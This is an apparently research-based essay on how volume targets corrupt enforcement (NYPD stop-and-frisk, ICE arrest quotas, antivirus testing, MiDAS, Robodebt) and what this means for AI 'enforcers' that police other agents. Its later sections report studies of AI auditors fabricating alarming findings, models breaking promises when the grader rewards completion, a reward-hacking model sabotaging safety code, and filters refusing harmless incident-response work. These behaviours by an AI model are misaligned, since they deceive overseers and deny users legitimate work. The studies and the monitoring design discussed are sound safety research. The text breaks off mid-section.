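A target for activity, such as an arrest quota, encourages officers to choose easy cases. If officers have a fixed number of hours and every arrest counts as one, they get the highest total by taking the quickest cases first, regardless of seriousness. Serious cases usually take longer. A detective may spend two weeks on a burglary ring, while a patrol officer can stop a dozen pedestrians in a shift.

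This can happen without anyone lying, and each arrest or stop may be lawful. But when a target rises faster than the number of quick, well-founded cases, officers can only meet it by pursuing weaker ones.

### New York's 4.4 million stops

New York's police stopped people 4.4 million times between January 2004 and June 2012. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), federal judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the department's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional. She found that supervisors had pressed officers for more stops without making sure the stops were lawful.

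About 6% of the stops led to an arrest, another 6% led to a summons, and the remaining 88% led to no further action. Officers frisked people for weapons 2.3 million times and found one in 1.5% of those frisks. The law requires only reasonable suspicion for a stop, so a stop that turns up nothing is not necessarily a mistake. But the grounds for suspicion were often thin or missing from the record. The share of stops for which the officer named no specific suspected crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009.

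Police stopped Black people disproportionately often. NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2021) restates the court's finding that 52% of those stopped were Black and 31% Hispanic, in a city whose population was roughly 23% Black and 29% Hispanic. Officers found weapons in 1.0% of stops of Black people, compared with 1.4% of stops of white people. The lower rate suggests that officers stopped Black people on weaker grounds.

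The number of recorded stops then fell from about 686,000 in 2011 to about 46,000 in 2014. Murders fell from 515 to 333 over the same years, by the department's count. The comparison makes it hard to believe that the city needed anything like 686,000 stops a year, though it doesn't prove that stops had no effect, because crime had already been falling for two decades.

Some of the collapse may also reflect stops that officers made but didn't record. ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), from a research institute at the City University of New York, looks at arrests and summonses for signs of such stops. Officers had a reason to make and record as many stops as possible when supervisors wanted them, but court oversight gave them a reason to leave some out.

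### A target of 3,000 immigration arrests a day

On 29 May 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, told Fox News that the administration was "looking to set a goal of a minimum of 3,000 arrests" a day for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and that President Trump would keep pushing the number higher. Roll Call's *As ICE arrests increased, a higher portion had no U.S. criminal record* (2026) quotes the interview. But that summer, government lawyers told a federal appeals court that nobody had directed ICE's leaders or field offices to meet any numerical quota. Even if officials distinguish between the two, agents may treat a goal set by their superiors as a quota.

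Axios' *Noncriminal ICE arrests spiked in June* (2025) reports that the share of ICE arrests involving people without criminal charges or convictions rose from about 21% in early May to 47% in early June, after what Axios calls a tripling of the quota. Arrests of people with charges or convictions also rose, but by less.

By autumn even that smaller increase seems to have disappeared. The Brennan Center reports that 63% of new detainees had a criminal conviction in the two weeks before Trump's inauguration, compared with 31% in the first two weeks of October 2025. Over that time ICE more than doubled its officers and agents, yet the number of people with a criminal history it detained each day was flat or falling. If the number with convictions was exactly flat, the halving of their share implies that total detentions roughly doubled and that the whole increase consisted of people without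 convictions.

Homeland Security said that 70% of the 595,000 people arrested between 20 January and 11 December 2025 had convictions or pending charges, according to the Washington Examiner's *Seven in 10 ICE arrests under Trump have criminal histories* (2025). Roll Call puts the share with convictions at about 36.5% for Trump's first year. Much of the gap comes from pending charges, some of which may end in acquittal. The Brennan Center adds that the government's "convicted criminals" include people whose only offence was something like driving without a licence.

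ICE arrests fell from about 9,000 a week in early January 2026 to about 7,000 a week in the six weeks after the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis on 24 January. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the share of people arrested who had no criminal record also fell, from 46% to 42%. Applying those shares to the weekly totals suggests that people without records accounted for about 60% of the drop, although the periods don't match exactly. Easy arrests appear to drop first when pressure eases, as one would expect if pressure had produced them.

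By early April, ICE was booking in fewer than 1,000 people a day, according to The Washington Times (2026). The pace recovered to an average of nearly 1,500 detentions a day by late August, about half of Miller's goal. In six states, arrests of people without criminal convictions more than doubled in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The target was probably not the only cause. The Deportation Data Project finds that ICE also began making many more arrests "at large", outside jails, where agents meet fewer people with a criminal record. ICE may have done this to meet the target, or it may have been a separate change of policy. These arrests are also not false positives in the ordinary sense, because people without convictions may still be in the country unlawfully. Julia Gelatt of the Migration Policy Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the data reflect senior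 officials' view that anybody without authorisation should be arrested. A count of arrests is a fairly direct measure of success at that aim, but a poor measure of success at the administration's other stated aim of concentrating on criminals.

### When more enforcement helps

Pressure for volume can do good. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2011), the economists Michael Makowsky and Thomas Stratmann found that when budget trouble led Massachusetts towns to write more traffic tickets, accidents and injuries fell. They relied on budget-driven differences in ticketing because police also write more tickets where there are more accidents, which would make a direct comparison of towns misleading. Their method assumes that budget trouble does not affect accidents in some other way, such as by changing how much people drive.

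The officers in these towns were presumably after the fines rather than trying harder to save lives, but the roads became safer anyway. Several features of speeding make that possible. It is common, so an officer who needs ten more tickets can find ten more speeding drivers. Officers measure it with a radar gun, which leaves less room for judgement. Correct tickets make drivers slow down, and a driver ticketed wrongly loses only some money and an afternoon in court.

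An enforcer AI that blocks a frequent, clearly defined violation, such as an agent sending customer data to an unapproved address, might be in a similar position. Rogue instances are rare, and the enforcer must identify them by judging another agent's intentions, so a demand for more removals is closer to the demand for more stops.

### What an enforcer could leave out, and which agents it would remove

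Like police chiefs, operators of enforcer AI are likely to want few serious incidents and plenty of action against threats. The predictions below rest only on the analogy with police work.

An enforcer's misses are the failures most likely to go unrecorded. If it examines an agent, decides that the agent is harmless and logs nothing, an investigator who later learns of a theft cannot tell whether the enforcer cleared the thief or never examined it. A company may never notice that an agent has copied its data, whereas a robbery victim knows about the robbery and can complain if the police refuse to record it. Logging every examination would show which agents the enforcer cleared, but the operator would still need planted threats or outside records, like Washington's emergency calls, to find out which of those agents were rogue.

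An enforcer can also downgrade the incidents it records. Under Microsoft's graduated controls, an enforcer could log the same episode as a minor restriction or as a serious incident. Suppose that 20 of the 50 rogue agents in the earlier example stole data. One version logs 20 serious incidents. Another catches the same agents but logs 12 of the thefts as "unusual file access" and reports only eight serious incidents. An operator who ranks versions by how few serious incidents occur under them will keep the second, even if it learned to use mild labels by accident during training.

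A version can also improve its numbers by choosing how to group events. If three agents take part in one attack, it can report one incident and three removals, which keeps its incident count low and its removal count high. Operators can prevent some of this by setting the rules for severity and grouping in advance and having another system apply them to the raw logs.

A hypothetical enforcer AI has 1,000 minutes of computing time a day. Confirming that a well-hidden agent is rogue takes 200 minutes. Removing an easy target, meaning a poorly defended agent with a slightly odd log, takes two minutes, and 1% of such agents are rogue.

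| How the enforcer spends its day | Removals | Rogue instances removed | Harmless agents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing well-hidden rogues | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Removing odd-looking, poorly defended agents | 500 | 5 | 495 |

Both strategies remove five rogue instances, but the second produces a hundred times as many removals overall. The five rogue instances it removes are also likely to be crude ones, while the well-hidden agents keep running.

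An agent may be poorly defended because it has no backup copy to restart it, or because no human has to approve stopping it. Its owner may also be a student who doesn't know how to appeal, whereas a bank whose payment agent goes down will call within minutes. Complaints are therefore a weaker check on the enforcer, and operators who count them against a version may favour versions that wrongly remove the agents of people who don't complain. Operators would do better to check a random sample of removals, including undisputed ones, and record whose agents were removed.

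The checks may also lead enforcers to do less, as in Los Angeles, where police made fewer arrests after oversight became closer. With software, the operator can at least run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and see which agents only the old version removes. If most of those agents were harmless, the lower count is an improvement.

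## Antivirus tests and benefit-fraud software: automated enforcers kept for their scores

Antivirus programs are probably the closest thing to enforcer AI that people already choose by measured results. They block or delete files they classify as harmful, and independent laboratories publish scores for them. Governments in Michigan and Australia have also used automated enforcers against people who had claimed benefits, and these systems made mistakes on a very large scale.

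In these cases, to different degrees, the software applied a bad rule, a score made the results look good, and the people affected could not effectively object. Only the misleading score is a form of the body-count problem, so it matters how much of the damage the score caused.

### How a laboratory tests antivirus programs

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer antivirus products on Windows 11 computers in March 2026, using the same 10,000 malicious files for each. Each product first scanned the files, with and without an internet connection. The testers then ran every file that the scans had not recognised. A file counted as missed if the product did not prevent or reverse all the file's changes to the computer within a set time.

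The score varies a good deal between these stages. McAfee's product detected 86.1% of the files offline and 99.2% online, and it protected the computer from 99.97% once it could also monitor the files as they ran.

The laboratory also puts a set of clean files through the same procedure and counts the false alarms, to catch programs that block too much. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains that a high malware score is "effortless" for a vendor that uses lax detection rules, and that the clean files stop vendors from tuning their products only to do well in tests. It adds that a single false alarm on a customer's computer can destroy data or make the system unavailable.

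Vendors sometimes tell AV-Comparatives, the testing laboratory, that a false alarm should not count because the software was too new, none of their users had complained, or other antivirus products flagged the same file. The laboratory rejects these excuses, and regards the last as a sign that vendors increasingly copy each other's verdicts. Enforcer AIs could also copy each other, and agreement between several of them would then be poor evidence that a removal was right.

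### One more virus, 17 more false alarms

AV-Comparatives combines the two scores into an award. It first groups products with similar protection rates, so a lead of one or two files, which could easily be luck, makes no difference. It then lowers the award for false alarms. A product in the top group gets the highest award, Advanced+, if it raised 10 or fewer. With 11 to 20 it gets Advanced, with 21 to 40 Standard, and with more than 40 only Tested, the lowest level. Products in weaker groups start from a lower award.

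| Product | Malicious files stopped, of 10,000 | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure and TotalAV | 9,998 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 9,997 | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Fortect | 9,995 | 10 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 9,993 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Malwarebytes | 9,959 | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 9,917 | 54 | Tested |
| Trend Micro | 9,909 | 8 | Tested |

F-Secure and TotalAV would have won on detection alone. Each stopped one more malicious file than Kaspersky but raised 17 more false alarms, so each received a lower award. Eight of the 20 products lost an award level because of false alarms. AV-Comparatives also marks products down for false alarms in a separate test of internet threats, the *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026).

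Antivirus programs that raise more false alarms don't always catch more malware. Panda raised by far the most false alarms and had the second-lowest protection rate. The trade-off between false alarms and missed malware is easier to see among products that share an engine, the component that recognises malware. F-Secure, TotalAV and Fortect all use Avira's engine and recognised the same share of files in the scans, but F-Secure and TotalAV went on to stop three more malicious files than Fortect and raised nine more false alarms. AV-Comparatives notes that products with the same engine can differ in their settings, their lists of trusted files and any additional engines, so the difference may not be due to the threshold for flagging a file.

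Fortect raised exactly 10 false alarms and got the same award as Kaspersky, which raised two, so a vendor just below the limit has little reason to improve. Neither report gives the number of clean files tested, so readers can't calculate false-positive rates or work out a product's precision on an ordinary computer, where nearly all files are clean.

The tests also can't show how often customers choose a bad product because of its detection rate. AV-Comparatives advises people not to buy based on a single test, and it publishes the raw rates for experts who worry less about false alarms. It justifies testing clean files by describing what vendors could do if nobody counted false alarms.

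### The version Qihoo 360 sent to the laboratories

Counting false alarms helps only if the laboratory tests the program that customers use. In 2015 the laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 had sent them versions its customers did not use. According to their statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every product Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine on by default and Qihoo's own engine off. Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results* reports that the choice of engine affected the number of false alarms.

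The laboratories withdrew every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year. In their joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, they wrote that the submitted products behaved "significantly differently" from those available to customers. Some of the special versions were on seemingly public pages of Qihoo's websites, so even a tester who downloaded the product instead of accepting a copy from the company could have got a special version. Softpedia reports that testers also caught Tencent, another Chinese company, tuning its product for tests.

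The detection rule may have worked well in the version of Qihoo's product that the laboratories tested. But the score was misleading because most customers weren't running that version, and few would check which engine their antivirus had switched on. A vendor is unlikely to prepare a special version for testing unless it expects the result to matter, so the case is good evidence that scores influence vendors. It doesn't show how many people bought or kept the product because of its certificates.

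The vendor of an enforcer AI could do the same by entering a trial with a better model than it later supplies, or with a different threshold. Operators can make this harder by testing the copy already running on their own network.

### MiDAS in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided many unemployment fraud cases without any human involvement. Bridge Michigan describes it as a $52 million system designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review.

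MiDAS could wrongly flag someone for fraud over a minor difference in how wages were reported. Northern Express describes a woman who worked part-time while collecting unemployment benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income. The employer had reported what she actually earned each week. The figures didn't match, so MiDAS classified the case as fraud.

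MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Its precision on the reviewed cases was therefore about 7%.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The table uses figures from the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

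| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The investigators seem to have prevented many mistakes, though they may also have received stronger cases to begin with. They still got 44% wrong, probably because they used the same rule as the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. Averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. If someone earns $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then loses the job, averaging those wages over all 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden income while collecting benefits.

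People accused by MiDAS had trouble objecting. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time. The woman with the part-time job learned the details of the accusation only at the end of her 18-month case. When people did appeal, only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld.

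The state reviewed only the cases of people who hadn't appealed, and it reversed 85% of the findings that MiDAS had made alone. Not appealing was therefore weak evidence of guilt, which is a good reason to check an enforcer AI's undisputed removals too.

The score is the hardest of the three causes to assess in Michigan. The 53,633 fraud cases would look like a great success to anyone who didn't know how many were real. The findings also brought in money, because each reviewed case carried a penalty. After the first batch of reviews, the state began refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people, or about $2,100 each, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Refunds eventually exceeded $20 million. Until the reversals, these errors would have appeared as income in the agency's accounts. But the reviews measured how often MiDAS was wrong,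 which cannot establish why officials kept it. A wish to save on staff could explain the decision equally well.

The automatic findings went on for about 22 months. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that the agency stopped them in August 2015 and committed to the change in 2017, when it settled a federal lawsuit. The agency finished reviewing the old cases in August 2017, nearly four years after the first of them.

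### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with income and ran for longer. It began with pilots in 2015, moved online in 2016, and relied on income averaging until November 2019. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income people declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single figure for the whole year. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated that average as the person's real income.

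Suppose, with invented benefit rules, that somebody earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. Benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. This person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 of wages across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. That income would have reduced each benefit payment by A$450, so the system calculates a debt of A$5,850 for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would be another A$585 here.

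The department had compared the same kinds of data for years, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Its officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new plan was to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many as officers would have handled in that time. The Royal Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money. If so, real debts were less common among the additional files.

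### An 80% success rate

The department defended Robodebt by saying that about 80% of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which the department denied. A summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes this dispute.

The more serious errors were in the 80%. When somebody didn't answer a letter, the system averaged the person's income and usually found a debt, which counted as a result. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. Many had probably never seen the letter, because the department used old addresses and online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond. The 80% figure therefore measured how often the system produced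 a debt, whether or not the debt was real.

The department later changed the procedure, and the changes included a required manual step before averaging. Under the new procedure, about 48% of the people who received a first letter ended up with no debt. Several things changed at once, so the difference doesn't measure the original error rate, but it suggests that the 80% depended heavily on how the department handled people who didn't answer.

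The department already had a much better measure. In 2014, before the scheme began, it compared debts calculated by averaging with more reliable manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed. It went ahead with the scheme despite this result. Some of the differences may have been small, so the figure does not mean that 95% of the debts were false.

### The warnings that officials set aside

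In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. A briefing that the minister signed in February 2015 still said the law would have to change. By March, the proposal for the cabinet left out averaging and claimed that no new legislation was needed.

Bad results also failed to reach the people in charge. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it. The inquiry heard that staff were afraid to deliver bad news. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained to superiors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, with no effect.

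Outside checks did little better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in early 2017, but officials from both departments misled the investigation. That April, the Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law, and ministers cited the report for years as proof. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled Social Services while the proposal was taking shape, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people the Royal Commission had referred. The anti-corruption commission sent neither official's case to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

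People could object to their debts, but the department had made that difficult. They had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the first letters, to push people towards the website.

Some people challenged their debts at a tribunal, and some won because averaging could not prove what they had earned. The department recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal, though an appeal might have led to a ruling with wider effect. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people had little chance of learning about them. The operator of an enforcer AI could do the same by restoring every agent whose owner complains without changing the threshold that caused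 the removals.

Averaging ended only after two people sued in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, said in September 2019 that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and some people will not receive their share until mid-2028 or later. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion and reports the inquiry's finding that the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

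### Savings that the budget had already counted

The evidence that officials kept an automated enforcer because of its numbers is stronger in Australia than in Michigan. Robodebt began in a branch of Human Services that was under growing pressure in 2014 to do more compliance work. In its 2015 budget, the government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Royal Commission concluded that, because of the focus on savings and numbers, it was "never an option to stop".

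However, this number was mostly a forecast, whereas an operator who keeps an enforcer for its removals is at least responding to something the enforcer did. Australian officials were trying to deliver savings the government had already announced. It became clear along the way that they never would, because they had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments document the assumptions and data behind such estimates in future.

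By 2017 some officials had their own conduct to hide as well as savings to protect, and stopping the scheme would have meant admitting that it was unlawful. They might have defended it even if no budget had depended on it.

Enforcer AI could have the same problem before it removes anything. If a security team wins funding by promising to remove 10,000 rogue agents a year, and the network turns out to contain 1,000, the team will have to explain the shortfall or lower the threshold for classifying an agent as rogue.

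## What AI models do when they are trained on a score

Training an AI model on a score strengthens whatever behaviour earned points, so the model changes in response to its results. Robodebt's software had no such feedback, so it was still averaging people's income in 2019, as it had in 2015. Most experiments on this kind of training concern chatbots and coding agents. The experiment closest to enforcer AI trained a model to investigate other models, and two of the scores it used made the model worse at investigating.

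### Better scores and worse answers

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that predicts which answers people would prefer. The predictions are imperfect, so a chatbot's score can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured when this happens. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Then they optimized a language model for high scores from a small reward model and tracked how the large one scored its answers.

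They pushed in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, which leaves the language model itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more common. Either way, the true score rose at first and then fell. These curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

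R is the gain in the true score. The distance d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α determines how quickly the true score rises at first, and β determines how much the reward model's errors lower it later. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Larger reward models gave higher peaks in the true score.

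For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the distance grows slowly as candidates are added. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true gain is 0.82 with 20 candidates, peaks at 0.83 with about 43, drops to 0.66 with 1,000, and reaches zero at about 180,000. So if the score is decent, picking once among 20 versions is unlikely to do much harm of this kind. Retraining has no similar limit on how far it moves the model, although Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also had to move the model further to get the same effect.

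A removal count is a worse measure than those reward models, which were at least built to approximate the true score. Version B beat version A on removals without any extreme selection. A removal count may be a poor measure from the start, whereas the curves describe a measure that starts out good and becomes less reliable as it is optimized harder.

### Auditors rewarded for alarming findings

Before releasing a model, developers increasingly have another AI question it over many turns to see whether it behaves badly. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to make Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model better at this questioning.

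The researchers first scored the auditor on how concerning its findings were, using ordinary production models as targets. Their second score was a yes-or-no reward, used on targets with a hidden behaviour that they had planted in the instructions. Both went wrong, because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

The first score works much like a count of flags, because an auditor that finds nothing wrong gets no credit. The second score's failure is more surprising, since the researchers knew the truth about every target. One likely reason is that every target had something to hide, so the auditor never lost points for suspecting an innocent one.

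Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and made half of the training targets harmless. The resulting auditor scored 99.6% for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Opus 4.6 model. They found the comparisons more robust than the earlier scores, but still needed the harmless targets to keep false positives low.

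They also sorted 81,000 transcripts by the strategy the auditor used. The best auditor ran controlled experiments, changing the framing or the scenario and noting how the target's answers changed. The auditor trained on the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative, and the one trained on alarming findings pressed its targets to confess or failed outright. Pressing a target until it confesses can create the evidence, much as the hovering helicopters in Vietnam made farmers run.

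This is direct evidence that a badly chosen score can spoil an AI whose job is to find misbehaviour in other AIs. However, it concerns retraining rather than choosing between finished versions, and the auditor had no power to remove anything. An auditor rewarded for removals would have the same incentive to exaggerate, and it could also destroy the agent that could prove it wrong.

### How a habit spreads through training

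A habit can become more common even if the score never mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes under selection. In its simplest form:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is how strongly each individual shows the trait, w is how many copies that individual leaves, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. In training, the "individuals" are possible answers, and the number of copies corresponds to how much more likely training makes each answer.

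The experiment used a toy model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. A trait that no action had could not spread.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a related idea to training a full-sized language model. It measures how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning starts and how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives. In the simplest equation of this type, the behaviour's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise at a steady rate proportional to that advantage. If a careless shortcut appears in 1% of an enforcer's decisions and its log-odds rise by 0.05 per training step (an invented figure), it reaches 50% of decisions after about 92 steps and 99% after about 184. An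 operator who checks at step 46 would find it in only about 9%.

The report's predictions of how much each part of the reward would improve had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs. Its equation also predicted, using only measurements from before training, whether a change of reward would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. The report did not study enforcers, but an operator could use the same method before retraining an enforcer on removals, to check whether its careless decisions already receive more reward than its careful ones.

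### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model may also learn something more general than a shortcut, which is to work out what gets rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and produce that. This "reward-seeking" is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that serves its users.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models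 were saved stages of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model lied far more when it believed that lying would score well, but it lied less than the early model when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A company that tested it only in the second situation would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

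Højmark and colleagues got similar results with harmless preferences about coding style, which they invented, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, versions of o3 from later in training increasingly followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, the balance between them changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary model's behaviour shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader, compared with 86 for the cheating version.

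The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. This was one person's project during a course, but the code and results are public. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain why o3 showed the effect and Olmo did not.

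Some theory supports that guess. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start.

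If a model gets 1,000 training steps in a single environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded on every step. If the same steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be rewarded on only 10 steps, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be rewarded on all 1,000.

This is a problem for anyone building an enforcer, because the obvious way to prepare it for unfamiliar threats is to train it on many kinds of threat. If its grader counts removals, the enforcer may learn to produce whatever the grader counts as a removal, and that lesson may carry over to new threats better than any other. Nobody has tested this on enforcers. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a kind of grader, so another reward-seeking agent could also try to satisfy an enforcer.

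In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. After it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When given code for AI safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of this other misbehavior, presumably because the model was no longer learning to defy its instructions.

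An enforcer rewarded for false reports might also misbehave in other ways, and it would have access to other agents when it did. But good behaviour seems to spread too. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that rewarding a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment beyond the behaviours it had rewarded. An enforcer rewarded for sparing harmless agents might therefore become more careful in other respects.

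### Safety filters that refuse harmless requests

Safety filters and models trained to refuse dangerous requests have long blocked harmless ones too. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them. The model had presumably learned to associate words like "kill" with refusals, which works well if the only test is whether it refuses harmful requests.

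Measuring both missed attacks and refusals of harmless requests has helped a great deal. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The first prototype was good at stopping attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. For the next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company measured refusals of ordinary traffic alongside successful attacks. That version cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05%.

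*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) cites far higher false-positive rates, 30 to 60%, for leading filters that check single messages. Those tests used harmless messages built to resemble harmful ones, but most ordinary traffic looks nothing like an attack. Before comparing two false-positive rates, an operator should ask which harmless cases each vendor used. An enforcer could have a tiny false-positive rate across a whole company and still remove most of the security team's agents, because their harmless work can resemble an attack.

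Hugging Face had this kind of problem in July 2026, when it tried to use AI to analyze the logs of a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company submitted large volumes of real attack commands to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker". According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work.

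Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The switch also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company. So the refusals did limited damage, but a company without the staff or hardware to run its own model might have been unable to do the analysis.

A provider that judged its safeguards by the number of malicious commands blocked would have counted blocking Hugging Face's requests as a success. The filter correctly identified the malicious commands in them, but it could not detect that the sender was the victim.

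### Detectors that fire too early

Felicia and colleagues built StepShield to test detectors of rogue coding agents. It contains 9,429 records of agents at work, based on 127 kinds of real security incident. A label marks the step at which each rogue agent first did something wrong. Each rogue run is paired with one in which an agent does the same task properly. They tested four detectors on 108 of these pairs, showing the detectors each run one step at a time, as a live monitor would see it.

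They argue that a detector's timing matters as much as whether it fires. A flag raised after the agent has deleted a database helps only investigators. They count a detection as timely if the first flag comes at the first rogue step or within the next three steps. The table applies their results to 1,000 runs, 81 of them rogue, which is the share in their larger test set.

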